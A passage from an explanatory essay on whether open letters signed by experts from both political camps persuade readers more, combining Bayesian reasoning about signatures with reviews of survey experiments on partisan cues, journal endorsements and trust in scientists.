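The easiest way to attract reluctant signers is to weaken the text until they have nothing to object to. Suppose the letter about the pesticide now says only that its safety deserves careful study. Experts of any politics would sign this with a probability of perhaps 0.9 if the pesticide causes cancer and 0.8 if it does not. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.13, and a mixed pair leaves the reader 56% confident that the pesticide causes cancer. It would take 16 independent signers of the vague letter to match the two signers of the specific one.

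Readers care whether the pesticide causes cancer, and the letter gives them almost no information about that, though its vague statement may well be true and the signers may be right to want the study. Political breadth is good evidence only when some of the signers had to give something up to accept the text. The 2019 statement on carbon dividends did better in this respect, because it committed its signers to a specific plan.

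An organiser faces a trade-off each time a reluctant expert asks for a change. Removing a sentence may bring in a signer with a high ratio but lower the ratio of everyone else on the list. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the claim the sentence contained, and readers of the final version can't see what the organiser removed.

### How many people did the organiser ask?

In 1877 the English judge Sir George Jessel complained about how litigants chose their expert witnesses. As MDDUS's *Trusting the experts* recounts, he described a man who consults six experts and finds three in his favour and three against. The man asks the favourable three to testify and pays the others their fees without calling them. Even if every witness is honest, the court gets a false impression of expert opinion.

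An organiser can do the same on a larger scale. Suppose there are 1,000 reluctant experts to ask. At the probabilities used above, about 400 would sign if the pesticide caused cancer and about 100 if it did not. An organiser who stops at fifty can fill the list in either case, so a reader learns almost nothing from seeing it. Adding fifty sympathetic names doesn't help, because those are even easier to find.

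The problem is worse when a list includes a single conservative name to show its breadth. If the organiser asked one reluctant expert, that signature has a ratio of 4. If the organiser asked twenty and needed only one to agree, the chance that at least one would sign is almost 100% if the claim is true and 88% if it is false. The ratio falls to 1.14, even though the signer did nothing differently, and a reader who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that to only 53%.

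A reader could correct for this if they knew how many experts the organiser asked. Fifty signatures from sixty requests would be impressive, but letters almost never report the number of requests, whereas a consensus message gives the share of experts who agree.

Some lists draw on a group whose full size is known. Every living former chair of the Federal Reserve signed the carbon dividends statement, so nobody could have chosen only the willing ones from a larger pool. A small, complete group like this may be better evidence than thousands of signatures from a profession of unknown size, although its members may still share the profession's biases.

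### Readers who look only for their own side

The rival account is that readers follow the signers from their own side and ignore the rest, without estimating how surprising each signature is.

The table below applies both accounts to the same letter, again assuming a ratio of 1.6 for each progressive signer and 4 for each conservative. In the last two columns, readers give signers from the other camp a ratio of 1.

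| Signers | Reader who weighs every name | Conservative who counts only conservatives | Progressive who counts only progressives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One progressive | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| One conservative | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| One of each | 86% | 80% | 62% |

Readers who give weight to every name find a mixed list more convincing than a list from their own camp, whichever camp that is, while readers who count only their own side find the two equally convincing. A fair test has to keep the same names from the reader's side on both lists and add names from the other side to only one. Replacing names from the reader's side with names from the other would confuse the comparison, because the conservative signers are already more informative than the progressive ones. Experiments with mixed and one-sided sponsors can make this comparison directly.

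Readers might also treat signatures from the other political side as evidence against a claim. If a progressive signature has a ratio of 0.8 for a conservative reader, one signature from each side takes that reader to 76%, less than the conservative signature would alone.

The rival account can describe thoughtful readers as well as tribal ones, because people can have good reasons to listen to their own side. In Calvert's model, a rational decision maker should, in some reasonable circumstances, seek out advisers who share their leanings, even when this advice is no easier to get and has no special value. Many statements also recommend a policy, and whether a ban's benefits outweigh its harms depends partly on values. An endorsement from someone who shares a reader's values helps the reader judge that question in a way that an opponent's does not.

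Agreement from the other side may also make people feel less divided from the other party without changing their minds on the issue. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with an AI chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing member of their own party, those who talked to an agreeing opponent reported an 11% smaller gap in how warmly they felt toward the two parties. They also saw the parties as 19% less far apart on the issue. Their own positions did not change, and neither did those of people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them, although that should have been just as surprising. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when people were surveyed again at least four weeks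 later.

The chatbots claimed no expertise, and people had chosen issues they cared about, on which opinions are hard to shift. People who heard an opponent agree with them also had little reason to change their minds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a mixed list of scientists would affect belief, but it does suggest that surprise can improve people's view of the other camp without changing their view of the issue.

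Which account is right matters less to an organiser who can publish only one letter to a politically mixed audience than to one who could publish two. Even if readers look only for names from their own side, a mixed letter reaches both camps instead of one. But if readers do behave that way, two separate letters would persuade just as many people without the compromises in wording that a mixed list requires. For an organiser who could publish two letters, mixing is worth those compromises only if readers give some weight to names from the other side.

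## Experiments comparing mixed and one-sided sponsors

People usually support a policy about as much when politicians from both camps back it as when only their own side does. They support it less when only the other side does. Most of this evidence is about politicians, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people the same letter with different political mixes of expert signers.

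### One pandemic plan, four sponsors

In the largest test, Flores, Cole and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2020 (*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, 2022). Each participant read either a pandemic plan that put public health first, with severe restrictions and an 18-month lockdown, or one that put economic recovery first, with fewer restrictions over six months.

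The researchers also randomly assigned the plan's proposer: liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. The politicians were, for example, Democrats and Republicans in the United States and Social Democrats and Moderates in Sweden. Participants then rated the plan and four of its parts, such as contact tracing, from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), and the researchers averaged the ratings.

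| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the other camp | 0.66 |
| A coalition of both camps | 0.93 |
| Experts | 0.99 |
| Politicians from the participant's own camp | 1.00 |

The coalition included both the participant's own politicians and their opponents, so comparing it with the participant's own side alone shows what the opponents' names add. If people treated an opponent's agreement as extra evidence, the coalition should have scored higher. It scored 0.07 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the explanation that readers look for names from their own side and give little weight to the rest.

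Nobody rated a plan without a sponsor, so the experiment can't show directly whether opponents' names lower support or allies' names raise it. The first is more likely, because plans from experts, who belonged to neither camp, got as much support as plans from a participant's own politicians.

Support depended more on the plan than on its sponsor. It averaged 1.26 for the public health plan and 0.49 for the economic one, a difference more than twice the gap between the two camps' politicians. This partisan gap was largest in Sweden and Italy and almost absent in the United Kingdom, and the American gap was not unusual.

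### What mixing gains in a divided population

If half the public belongs to each camp, a plan from one camp's politicians averages 0.83 on a scale from −3 to +3, with 1.00 from their supporters and 0.66 from their opponents. A coalition's plan gets 0.93 from everyone, a gain of 0.10 points. The published statistics imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the effect size is about 0.07. If the 0.07-point difference between a coalition's plan and one from the participant's own camp is only noise, the gain could be as large as 0.17 points, or an effect size of about 0.12.

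The gain depends on the audience:

| Share of the audience in the sponsors' camp | One-sided sponsors | Coalition | Gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.93 | +0.27 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.93 | +0.10 |
| About four in five | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.93 | −0.07 |

Mixing helps organisers most when they need to reach the other camp, and hardly at all when they are addressing their own. An organiser who could give each camp its own version, with its own politicians on it, would get 1.00 from everybody. On these figures, that is slightly better than one mixed letter, though the difference may not be real.

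The coalition did well only because people gave more weight to the half from their own side. Before reading the plan, participants had rated how much they liked and trusted each group of politicians and how warmly they felt towards it. On average they gave their own side 0.65 and the other side −1.76, on the same scale from −3 to +3. If support for the coalition's plan had been halfway between support for the two camps' plans, it would have been 0.83, and mixing would have gained nothing in an evenly divided population. Actual support was 0.93, which matches an average that gives the participant's own side about four fifths of the weight.

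Experts scored 1.15 on the same ratings, well above participants' own politicians, but the experts' plans were no more popular than the politicians' plans. Being liked seems to make a sponsor's plans more popular only up to a point.

The gain from mixing sponsors and the advantage for sponsors from the participant's own party were both larger in a follow-up experiment. Between 30 October and 15 November 2020, around the presidential election, Flores and colleagues asked 2,463 of the earlier American participants about plans for sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats gave an average of 1.13 to plans from Joe Biden and Democratic policymakers and −0.15 to plans from Donald Trump and Republican policymakers. Republicans gave 1.36 to their own side's plans and −0.05 to the Democrats'. Plans from a coalition or from experts, which the paper groups together, averaged 0.96.

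If the two parties were equal in size, one-sided sponsors would average about 0.57. A coalition or a group of experts, at 0.96, would do roughly 0.4 points better, about four times the difference in the first experiment. But two matched messages would average about 1.25. The comparison is rough because the 0.96 includes independents and combines the coalition with the experts. It still suggests that in the middle of an election, a party's own leaders have an advantage that a coalition can't match.

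### Trump, Fauci and the two together

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments from 2020 to 2022 with 85,191 respondents. The first tested two sponsors, separately and together: Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, and Donald Trump, the Republican president he was advising in 2020, whom most Democrats disliked.

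In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, researchers asked 14,946 Americans how likely they would be to take a safe, effective and free one. Some people read that Trump had endorsed it, some that Fauci had, and some that both had. Others read about endorsers such as their own doctor or pharmacy, and a control group read about no endorser. About two thirds of the control group said they would probably get vaccinated.

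Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9 points on average. Democrats became less willing, while strong Republicans became somewhat more willing. Fauci's endorsement raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, the effects cancelled out and the division between the parties disappeared.

The result looks encouraging for mixed lists when compared with Trump's endorsement alone, since adding Fauci undid the damage. But adding Trump to Fauci's endorsement erased the gain from Fauci alone. Fauci was also not a Democratic politician, and his endorsement that month worked about equally well on both parties. Pairing them therefore tests the effect of adding a politician to an expert, which is close to what organisers do when they add political celebrities to a list of scientists.

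In March and April 2021 the researchers ran a second round with eight endorsers, and no endorsement reliably raised intentions. An endorsement from Biden, by then president, lowered intentions by about 10 points, and one from Barack Obama lowered them by 11. Fauci's average effect turned slightly negative but was too small to distinguish from zero.

The second round surveyed a different group of people. In October 2020 nobody had been able to get a vaccine, so the sample represented all adults. By the following spring almost half of adults had received a dose, and the researchers questioned only the 7,249 people in their survey who had not. Many of the people who were easiest to persuade had already been vaccinated and were therefore left out. The Democrats who remained may have had weak ties to their party or wondered why a vaccine needed so much advertising.

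Trump had also begun to attack Fauci after losing the election, and the researchers can't separate the effect of those attacks from the effect of the change in the sample. The drop in Fauci's effect is therefore poor evidence that he had lost the public's trust. The first round is better evidence of how endorsements affect people who haven't yet decided.

### Guidance and information moved both parties alike

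The same researchers then tried messages without politicians. In June 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised that unvaccinated people should wear masks in indoor public places but vaccinated people need not. The researchers asked about 31,000 people what the rule should be, and for half of them added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to the option matching this advice. The added words raised the share choosing it from about 24% to 30%, with practically no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

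By September the agency was recommending that everyone wear masks again. The same few words raised support for that rule by 1.5 points, from 68%, again equally in both parties. The agency had recommended a looser rule in June, so people were not simply following the advice that suited their politics.

Plain facts about how contagious the virus was, or how well vaccines and boosters worked, had more varied effects. Some raised people's intention to get vaccinated by a similar amount across the political spectrum, while others had almost no effect on anyone. The evidence that both parties responded equally is weaker than for the mask guidance. In two of the five information experiments, the samples were too small to rule out a 10-point difference between the parties.

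An organiser can avoid dividing an audience by recruiting sponsors from both parties, by leaving politicians out, or by speaking through an institution that people don't associate with either party.

### When readers guess the signers' politics

Readers may treat a list as one-sided even when they are told nothing about it. Votruba and Kwan (2015), in *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive*, tested this with the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Obama signed in 2010. In November 2013, weeks after a dispute over the law shut down the federal government, they asked 287 people online to imagine a ten-member state legislature that had consulted experts and voted to adopt an optional part of the law.

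Some participants read that nine of the ten members had voted in favour, and others read that six had. Half of each group also learned that the legislature had five Democrats and five Republicans. Everyone then rated the measure from 1 to 7.

| Vote in favour | Party split not stated | Told that the legislature was half Democratic, half Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4.62 | 4.41 |
| 9 of 10 | 4.36 | 5.12 |

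When people weren't told the party split, a near-unanimous vote persuaded them no more than a narrow one. Their guesses about who was in the legislature explain why. After a nine-to-one vote, they imagined about seven Democrats and three Republicans, while after a six-to-four vote they imagined a more even group. Near-unanimity made the legislature look partisan, much as it can make a field of scientists look captured.

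Once people knew that the parties were equally represented, agreement again affected their views. The rating after a vote of nine to one rose from 4.36 to 5.12, an effect size of about 0.47. With roughly 60 people in each group, the true effect size could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Participants' willingness to pay higher taxes for the measure also rose, from 3.76 to 4.73 out of 7.

Stating the party split helped only one of the votes because only that split revealed that many Republicans had supported a Democratic president's law. If five members are Republicans and nine members vote yes, at least four Republicans must have voted yes. If only six vote yes, one Republican is enough.

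This is the best evidence for mixed lists, because it comes from an audience that had little need for names from the other side. Only 12% of the participants were Republicans and 40% were Democrats, so most of the gain probably came from people who already liked the law and were impressed that its opponents had voted for it. Readers who count only names from their own side would not have reacted this way. An older experiment by Harkins and Petty, which Votruba and Kwan cite, similarly found that several sources on a committee persuaded people more than one source did, except when people learned that the members were very alike.

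But the study has weaknesses that matter for expert statements. Its sponsors were invented legislators, and its sample was small and had few conservatives. The researchers recommend repeating it with a more representative sample. Flores and colleagues, with about 45 times as many participants, found no sign that opponents' names add anything. Both results may hold if mixing helps mainly when readers would otherwise suspect a list of being partisan. In the pandemic experiment, the sponsors' politics were clear.

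### Experts with a party label

Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, come closest to providing the evidence about experts needed to judge expert statements. In a 2012 survey, they gave about 2,000 Americans a background note on each of nine foreign policy questions, from Chinese currency manipulation to an airstrike on Iran's nuclear programme. One group read only the note. The others also read what many experts thought, and the researchers described those experts as Republicans, as Democrats or without mentioning a party. The information was otherwise identical.

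Each attribution was true, since some members of both parties held the view in question. The wording varied a little, with the Republican version citing "Many Republican economists" for climate policy but Republicans in Congress for the treaty on the International Criminal Court.

The paper reports how much each version changed the share of people agreeing with the experts, separately for Democrats and Republicans. Averaging those changes over the two parties gives the following gains, in percentage points:

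| Type of question | Experts from the reader's party | Experts with no stated party | Experts from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little party division, most people not yet in agreement (4 questions) | 17.8 | 15.9 | 10.1 |
| Moderate party division (3 questions) | 5.5 | 6.8 | −1.2 |
| Strong party division (2 questions) | 4.8 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| All nine | 10.8 | 9.8 | 4.1 |

The groups ranked in the same order as in the pandemic experiment. Experts from the reader's own party did best, experts with no label did almost as well, and experts from the other party did much worse. In an evenly divided population, experts labelled with one party would gain about 7 points and unlabelled experts about 10. An organiser whose signers have no visible politics therefore gets most of the gain that signers from each reader's own party would provide. Mixing signers from both parties can't add much to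 that unless readers suspect the list is partisan.

The small gap between experts from a reader's own party and unlabelled experts could be chance, but the gap between either of these and experts from the other party is too large for that. Individual results in the paper are much less certain, because each group contained only about 180 to 240 people from each party, which gives a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

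The questions with little party division produced the largest gains. Among Republicans, 8% initially agreed with experts that the United States should not retaliate against China over its currency. That share rose by 20 points when the experts were Republicans and by 18 when they were Democrats. People with no settled view, or with one their party had not taken up, were receptive to experts almost regardless of the experts' party.

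The opposite happened with cap and trade, a system that limits total greenhouse gas emissions and lets companies trade permits. About 58% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported it initially. Hearing that many Republican economists favoured it raised Republicans' support by 11 points and lowered Democrats' support by the same amount. In a population split evenly between the two parties, the endorsement would have changed who supported the policy but not the overall level of support.

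The Democrats' reaction is a problem for the idea that a surprising endorsement is strong evidence. A Republican economist who supported cap and trade in 2012 was going against the party, so Democrats should have become more confident that it was a good policy. Guisinger and Saunders call the finding curious. One explanation is that people also use an endorsement to infer what kind of policy it is, and a Democrat might suspect that anything Republican economists like favours business. People have less reason to make this kind of inference when experts endorse a plain fact.

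### Experts who look as if they have politics

People can notice experts' values even when the experts have no party label. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, studied a dispute about vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. They sorted 1,538 American adults by their views of a good society. Some preferred traditional hierarchy and individual responsibility, and others preferred equality and collective responsibility. The researchers expected the first group to see more risk in compulsory vaccination, because it seems to condone sex among young people and overrides family decisions.

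In the main part of the experiment, 1,032 people read an argument for compulsory vaccination and an argument against it, each from an invented expert. The team hinted at the experts' values through their appearance and the titles of their publications (Kahan 2010, *Fixing the Communications Failures*). One expert might have grey hair and a suit, another a beard and a denim shirt.

When the traditional-looking expert attacked the vaccine and the egalitarian-looking one defended it, the two groups of participants moved further apart. CancerNetwork's *Cultural values sway public risk perception of HPV vaccine* quotes the researchers' conclusion that division grows when people hear the argument they favour from someone who shares their values and the opposing argument from someone who doesn't. When the experts swapped arguments, the groups did not move apart.

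The experiment shows that people can be willing to consider an unwelcome argument when it comes from someone they didn't expect to make it, and that an expert's clothes and book titles are enough to create that expectation. But its experts disagreed with each other, so it can't show how people react when a traditional expert and an egalitarian one sign the same text.

### Speaking against one's own side

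Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether Republicans who accept climate science are more convincing because they are saying something many Republican voters don't want to hear. They showed people corrections of false claims about the scientific consensus and varied the party of the person making the correction. Corrections from Republicans were the most likely to make people accept the consensus, although the size of the effect depended on the reader's party. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Republicans persuaded people of every political affiliation and were more persuasive than scientists.

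The researchers suggest that the corrections worked because they were rare and politically risky. In an article for a general audience, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), they cite Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Readers of either party have reason to think a politician means a statement that could end his career.

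These results support recruiting reluctant signers more than they support political balance. A list of scientists and one or two Republican politicians might get most of its effect from the politicians.

*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) gives reason to doubt that the effect is general. In its experiment on climate change, the threat from COVID-19 and the effectiveness of vaccines, corrections that cited a scientific consensus never worked better than ordinary ones. The title indicates that partisan messages had limited effects too. The benefit of an unexpected Republican may therefore be specific to climate science, where the party's position is unusually well known.

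Only one of these studies measured what people did. In October 2021 researchers spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump recommending the vaccine in interviews with the conservative channel Fox News. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports that the advertisements led to an average of 103 more vaccinations in each county that got them. Across 1,014 counties, that is about 104,000 vaccinations, at roughly a dollar each.

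If the estimate is right, this campaign was very cheap. But the true effect per county could be anywhere from about 50 fewer vaccinations to about 260 more. The campaign also used a single messenger whom conservatives trusted, so it is evidence for matching messengers to an audience.

### Balanced panels of ordinary citizens

Some governments and researchers convene a *consensus conference*, in which a panel of citizens, chosen to be representative and therefore politically mixed, spends several days studying a policy, questioning experts and debating. In *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?*, Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021) asked whether just hearing the outcome changes other people's minds. They ran five online studies with 1,359 Americans and told participants that the panel represented all political parties equally.

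One of the policies was "baby bonds", a proposal to give every newborn a government savings account. Support for it had fallen from 43% to 13% at a real conference. In the third study, 64% of people who had heard nothing about the conference endorsed baby bonds, compared with 40% of those who had heard the result. Another group read an invented figure, that only 13% of financial experts supported the proposal, and 60% of them endorsed it. Results were similar in the fourth study, where 70% endorsed the proposal at the start, 43% after hearing about the panel and 60% after hearing about the experts.

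The shift was about the same for liberal and conservative participants, as far as the samples could show, even though the results on baby bonds and a higher minimum wage went against policies that liberals tend to favour. However, the fifth study covered eight issues and found no reliable difference between the panel and the experts. The advantage in the earlier studies came mostly from baby bonds, an idea few people would have had firm opinions about.

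The citizen panel's success can't be credited to its political balance, because the panel differed from the experts in other ways. Its members were ordinary people who had heard both sides, and participants learned how far the members' views had shifted. In an experiment that didn't specify either group's politics, economists also persuaded people less than a generic sample of the public did.

### Names and arguments work separately

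The argument in a letter may persuade people whoever signs it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished*, tested whether loyalty to a party leader stops people from listening. The experiment used 48 short arguments on 24 policy issues. More than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden took part, according to the university's announcement, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023).

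On each issue, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that, according to the CIA, waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some also learned that Trump supported the practice. The leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the argument did. But the argument changed opinions by about the same amount whether or not people knew their leader disagreed with it. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data independently and got the same results.

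People thus appear to add the two influences together. As a hypothetical example, suppose an argument moves someone 0.3 points towards a policy on a seven-point scale, and their leader's opposition moves them 0.4 points away. They end up 0.1 points below where they started, instead of 0.4 points below without the argument. A statement can therefore be useful even when a politician's opposition has a larger effect.

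The finding weakens one argument for mixed lists, that readers must see a name from their own side before they will consider the reasoning. The experiment is not conclusive, because the leaders opposed the arguments instead of sponsoring them. Participants also saw only a leader's position, without the supporting commentary that partisan media provide in real disputes.

### How much of the evidence is about experts?

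Sorting the studies by whose politics the researchers varied shows how little of this evidence is about expert signers.

| Study | Sponsors | Mixed group compared with a one-sided one? |
|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues | Politicians | Yes |
| Baxter-King and colleagues | Politicians and Fauci | Partly: Trump and Fauci, together and separately |
| Votruba and Kwan | State legislators | Partly: an even party split, stated or unstated |
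| Benegal and Scruggs | Politicians | No |
| Tappin and colleagues | Party leaders | No |
| *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* | Trump | No |
| Guisinger and Saunders | Mostly experts | No |
| Kahan and colleagues | Invented experts | No |
| Sloman and colleagues | Citizens | No |

Six of the nine experiments used politicians as sponsors. Neither of the two that varied experts' politics had experts from different camps jointly sponsor a text. The three that included a mixed group used either politicians or one politician and one expert.

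Results about politicians probably exaggerate how much political mixing can help a list of scientists. Participants in the pandemic experiment strongly disliked the other side's politicians and liked experts more than their own side's politicians, so a group of experts has much less dislike to overcome. How far this holds depends on whether people still see the experts as non-partisan, since trust in scientists varies with politics and can change. For an issue that already divides the parties, the even party split in the legislature experiment may be the better guide, because readers there assumed a political slant that nobody had mentioned.

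A direct test would be simple to design, but the main difficulty would be recruiting enough readers. Researchers would show each group of readers the same letter, signed by conservative experts, progressive experts, both, experts whose politics aren't shown, or no one. The first three versions would need to state the signers' politics clearly. If mixing experts has as small an effect as mixing politicians did in the pandemic experiment, an effect size of about 0.07, each version would need roughly 3,200 readers to detect it reliably. Detecting a difference between a mixed list and a list from the reader's own camp could take more than 6,000.

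## How political advocacy and rival letters weaken a statement

Experts who argue for a policy usually keep the public's trust, but a journal that backs a candidate loses a lot of trust among that candidate's opponents. When a rival letter appears, people trust the experts about as much as before but become slightly less sure of their claims, and few readers can tell whether the rivals know the subject. Both results matter for premise 4, which requires that experts keep their credibility when they sign and that their message survives contradiction.

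### What an endorsement cost *Nature*

*Nature*, *Scientific American* and the *Lancet* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how *Nature*'s endorsement affected its reputation. In late July and early August 2021, 4,260 Americans took an online survey. Half, chosen at random, read a short summary of the endorsement, including its criticism of Trump's handling of the pandemic, with a screenshot and a link. The rest read a message in the same format about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 people who supported either Biden or Trump.

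| Outcome | Change among Trump supporters (standard deviations) | Change among Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Biden would have handled the pandemic better in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
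| Humans are causing climate change | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Trump supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge fell by 0.85 standard deviations, about seven times the gain in belief from a typical consensus message. Among Biden supporters, the only statistically significant change was a rise of 0.11 in the same measure. If the public were evenly split between the two groups, average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations.

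The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone easy-to-read articles about new COVID-19 variants and how well the vaccines worked against them, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the control group asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading quickly at the time, so the information was useful to them.

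The endorsement did not make either group think better of Biden. But the survey took place nine months after the election, when few people were still making up their minds about the two men, so it can't show whether the editorial won any votes in October 2020.

Before showing the messages, Zhang asked people how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trust fell two to three times as far among Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that people learned something about the journal and revised their opinion of it. If the message had merely irritated them, trust should have fallen about equally in both groups.

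Other results suggest the damage was limited. The survey also quoted an editorial, attributed to *Nature*, stating that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The first group was reminded of the endorsement, but Trump supporters in that group were not significantly less likely to believe the 97% figure or that humans are causing climate change. People seem to have judged a familiar claim separately from the journal that repeated it. Zhang did not survey anyone again, so the fall in trust may have been brief.

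Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature*. They found weaker evidence that trust in scientists generally had fallen. However, *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* reports that this trust did fall in three preregistered experiments with 6,281 participants. According to *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, a critic of such endorsements, some participants read a neutral description of a journal, and others read the same description with excerpts from its real endorsement in 2020 or 2024. Trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives, and hardly changed among liberals.

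### Why backing a policy costs less

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues ran a similar test of policy advocacy. As a co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, more than 1,200 American adults read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of his Facebook post, which ranged from reporting a finding to calling for a particular policy. Wilson's credibility was about equally high in five versions but lower in the one that called for more nuclear power plants. None of the six changed people's trust in climate scientists as a group.

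*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) also varied the subject, and found that advocating a solution could raise or lower a scientist's credibility depending on the issue. Large surveys suggest that the public welcomes some advocacy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that most respondents in most countries trusted scientists and agreed that they should engage more in society and policymaking. It also found that 83% wanted scientists to communicate more with the public. But people who like the idea of scientists in politics may be imagining scientists who agree with them. The case of Dr. Wilson and nuclear plants is a better guide to how people react when they disagree with the scientist.

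Praise for one candidate counts against the other, while a policy can have supporters in both parties. A candidate also has positions on taxes, abortion and many other subjects outside a science journal's expertise, whereas a climate scientist who recommends cutting emissions is still talking about the climate. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, places advocacy on a scale from describing findings to urging political tactics, and expects the risk to credibility to rise toward the political end. Zhang puts voting advice near that end and Dr. Wilson's posts lower down.

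The two experiments fit Donner's scale, but they also differ in other ways. The source was a journal in one and an individual in the other, and they took place seven years apart, with a pandemic in between. A cleaner test would have the same source back a policy for some readers and a candidate for others. Donner warned, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that scientists should not treat Kotcher's result as permission to say anything they like.

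Most open letters call for a policy, so their signers are probably on the safer part of the scale. They would move toward the riskier part if the policy became one party's slogan, because readers might then take support for the policy as support for the party.

Political advocacy by scientists can do harm that a survey of the public would not detect. In the 1980s about 60% of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences signed a petition against the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Frank Press, then the Academy's president, told Pielke in 2006 that the Academy never studied the plan because politicians would have dismissed any report as coming from an institution that had already taken sides. This is one man's recollection two decades later, and supporters of the shield might have dismissed a critical report anyway. But if Press was right, the signers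 damaged the Academy's credibility while keeping their own.

### Scientists who show their politics

Scientists can also reveal their politics outside any letter. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, in *Politicized scientists*, analysed posts by 98,000 scientists on Twitter from 2016 to 2022 and found a lot of political expression. They then showed invented profiles of academics with different politics to 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists. Politically neutral academics seemed the most credible. As the posts became more partisan, left or right, credibility fell steadily and people became less willing to read the academic's work. The penalty was largest among readers on the opposite side.

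To show that a mixed list is balanced, organisers have to tell readers which signers are conservative and which are progressive, and each label may make that signer less credible. The labels are most likely to be worth this loss of credibility when readers already assume that a list leans to one side, as they did with Votruba and Kwan's imaginary legislature.

### The trust gap, and what happens when a conservative vouches

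American conservatives trust scientists less than liberals do, but the two groups once trusted them about equally. *Larregue's Critique of Cofnas et al. (2017)* cites a long-running national survey in which 49% of conservatives and 48% of liberals had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community in 1974. By 2010, 38% of conservatives and 50% of liberals did.

In the best recent measurement of trust in scientists, *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2025), 7,800 Americans each rated scientists from four of 35 occupations on a seven-point scale. According to *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025), liberals rated all 35 higher than conservatives did, including petroleum geologists and industrial chemists, whose work helps business. The gap was widest for climatologists, virologists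 and environmental scientists. The most conservative participants gave an average rating of 4.93 and the most liberal 5.75, so both groups trusted scientists more than they distrusted them.

Cofnas and colleagues suggested in 2017 that conservatives distrust scientists because scientific institutions engage in political activism. This is consistent with the results on endorsements, but it doesn't easily explain the gap in trust in mathematicians, unless people blame all scientists for what a few do. Altenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, propose that people trust scientists whose politics they believe match their own. Conservatives would then distrust scientists because they see them as liberal. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* cites surveys in which the share of conservative Republicans who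 saw scientists as liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014. Most Americans, including moderate and liberal Republicans, saw scientists as neither liberal nor conservative.

If Altenmüller and colleagues are right, showing conservatives that some scientists are on their side should raise trust. Gligorić and colleagues tested this in two ways, using only conservative participants. Some read that respected conservatives, such as Henry Kissinger, had publicly signalled their trust in scientists. Others read that about 400,000 conservative scientists were working in the United States. Three other groups read that scientists protect the order and stability of communities, that they create jobs, or that most conservatives have confidence in them. None of the five messages raised trust above the control group's level, even among those who identified strongly as conservatives.

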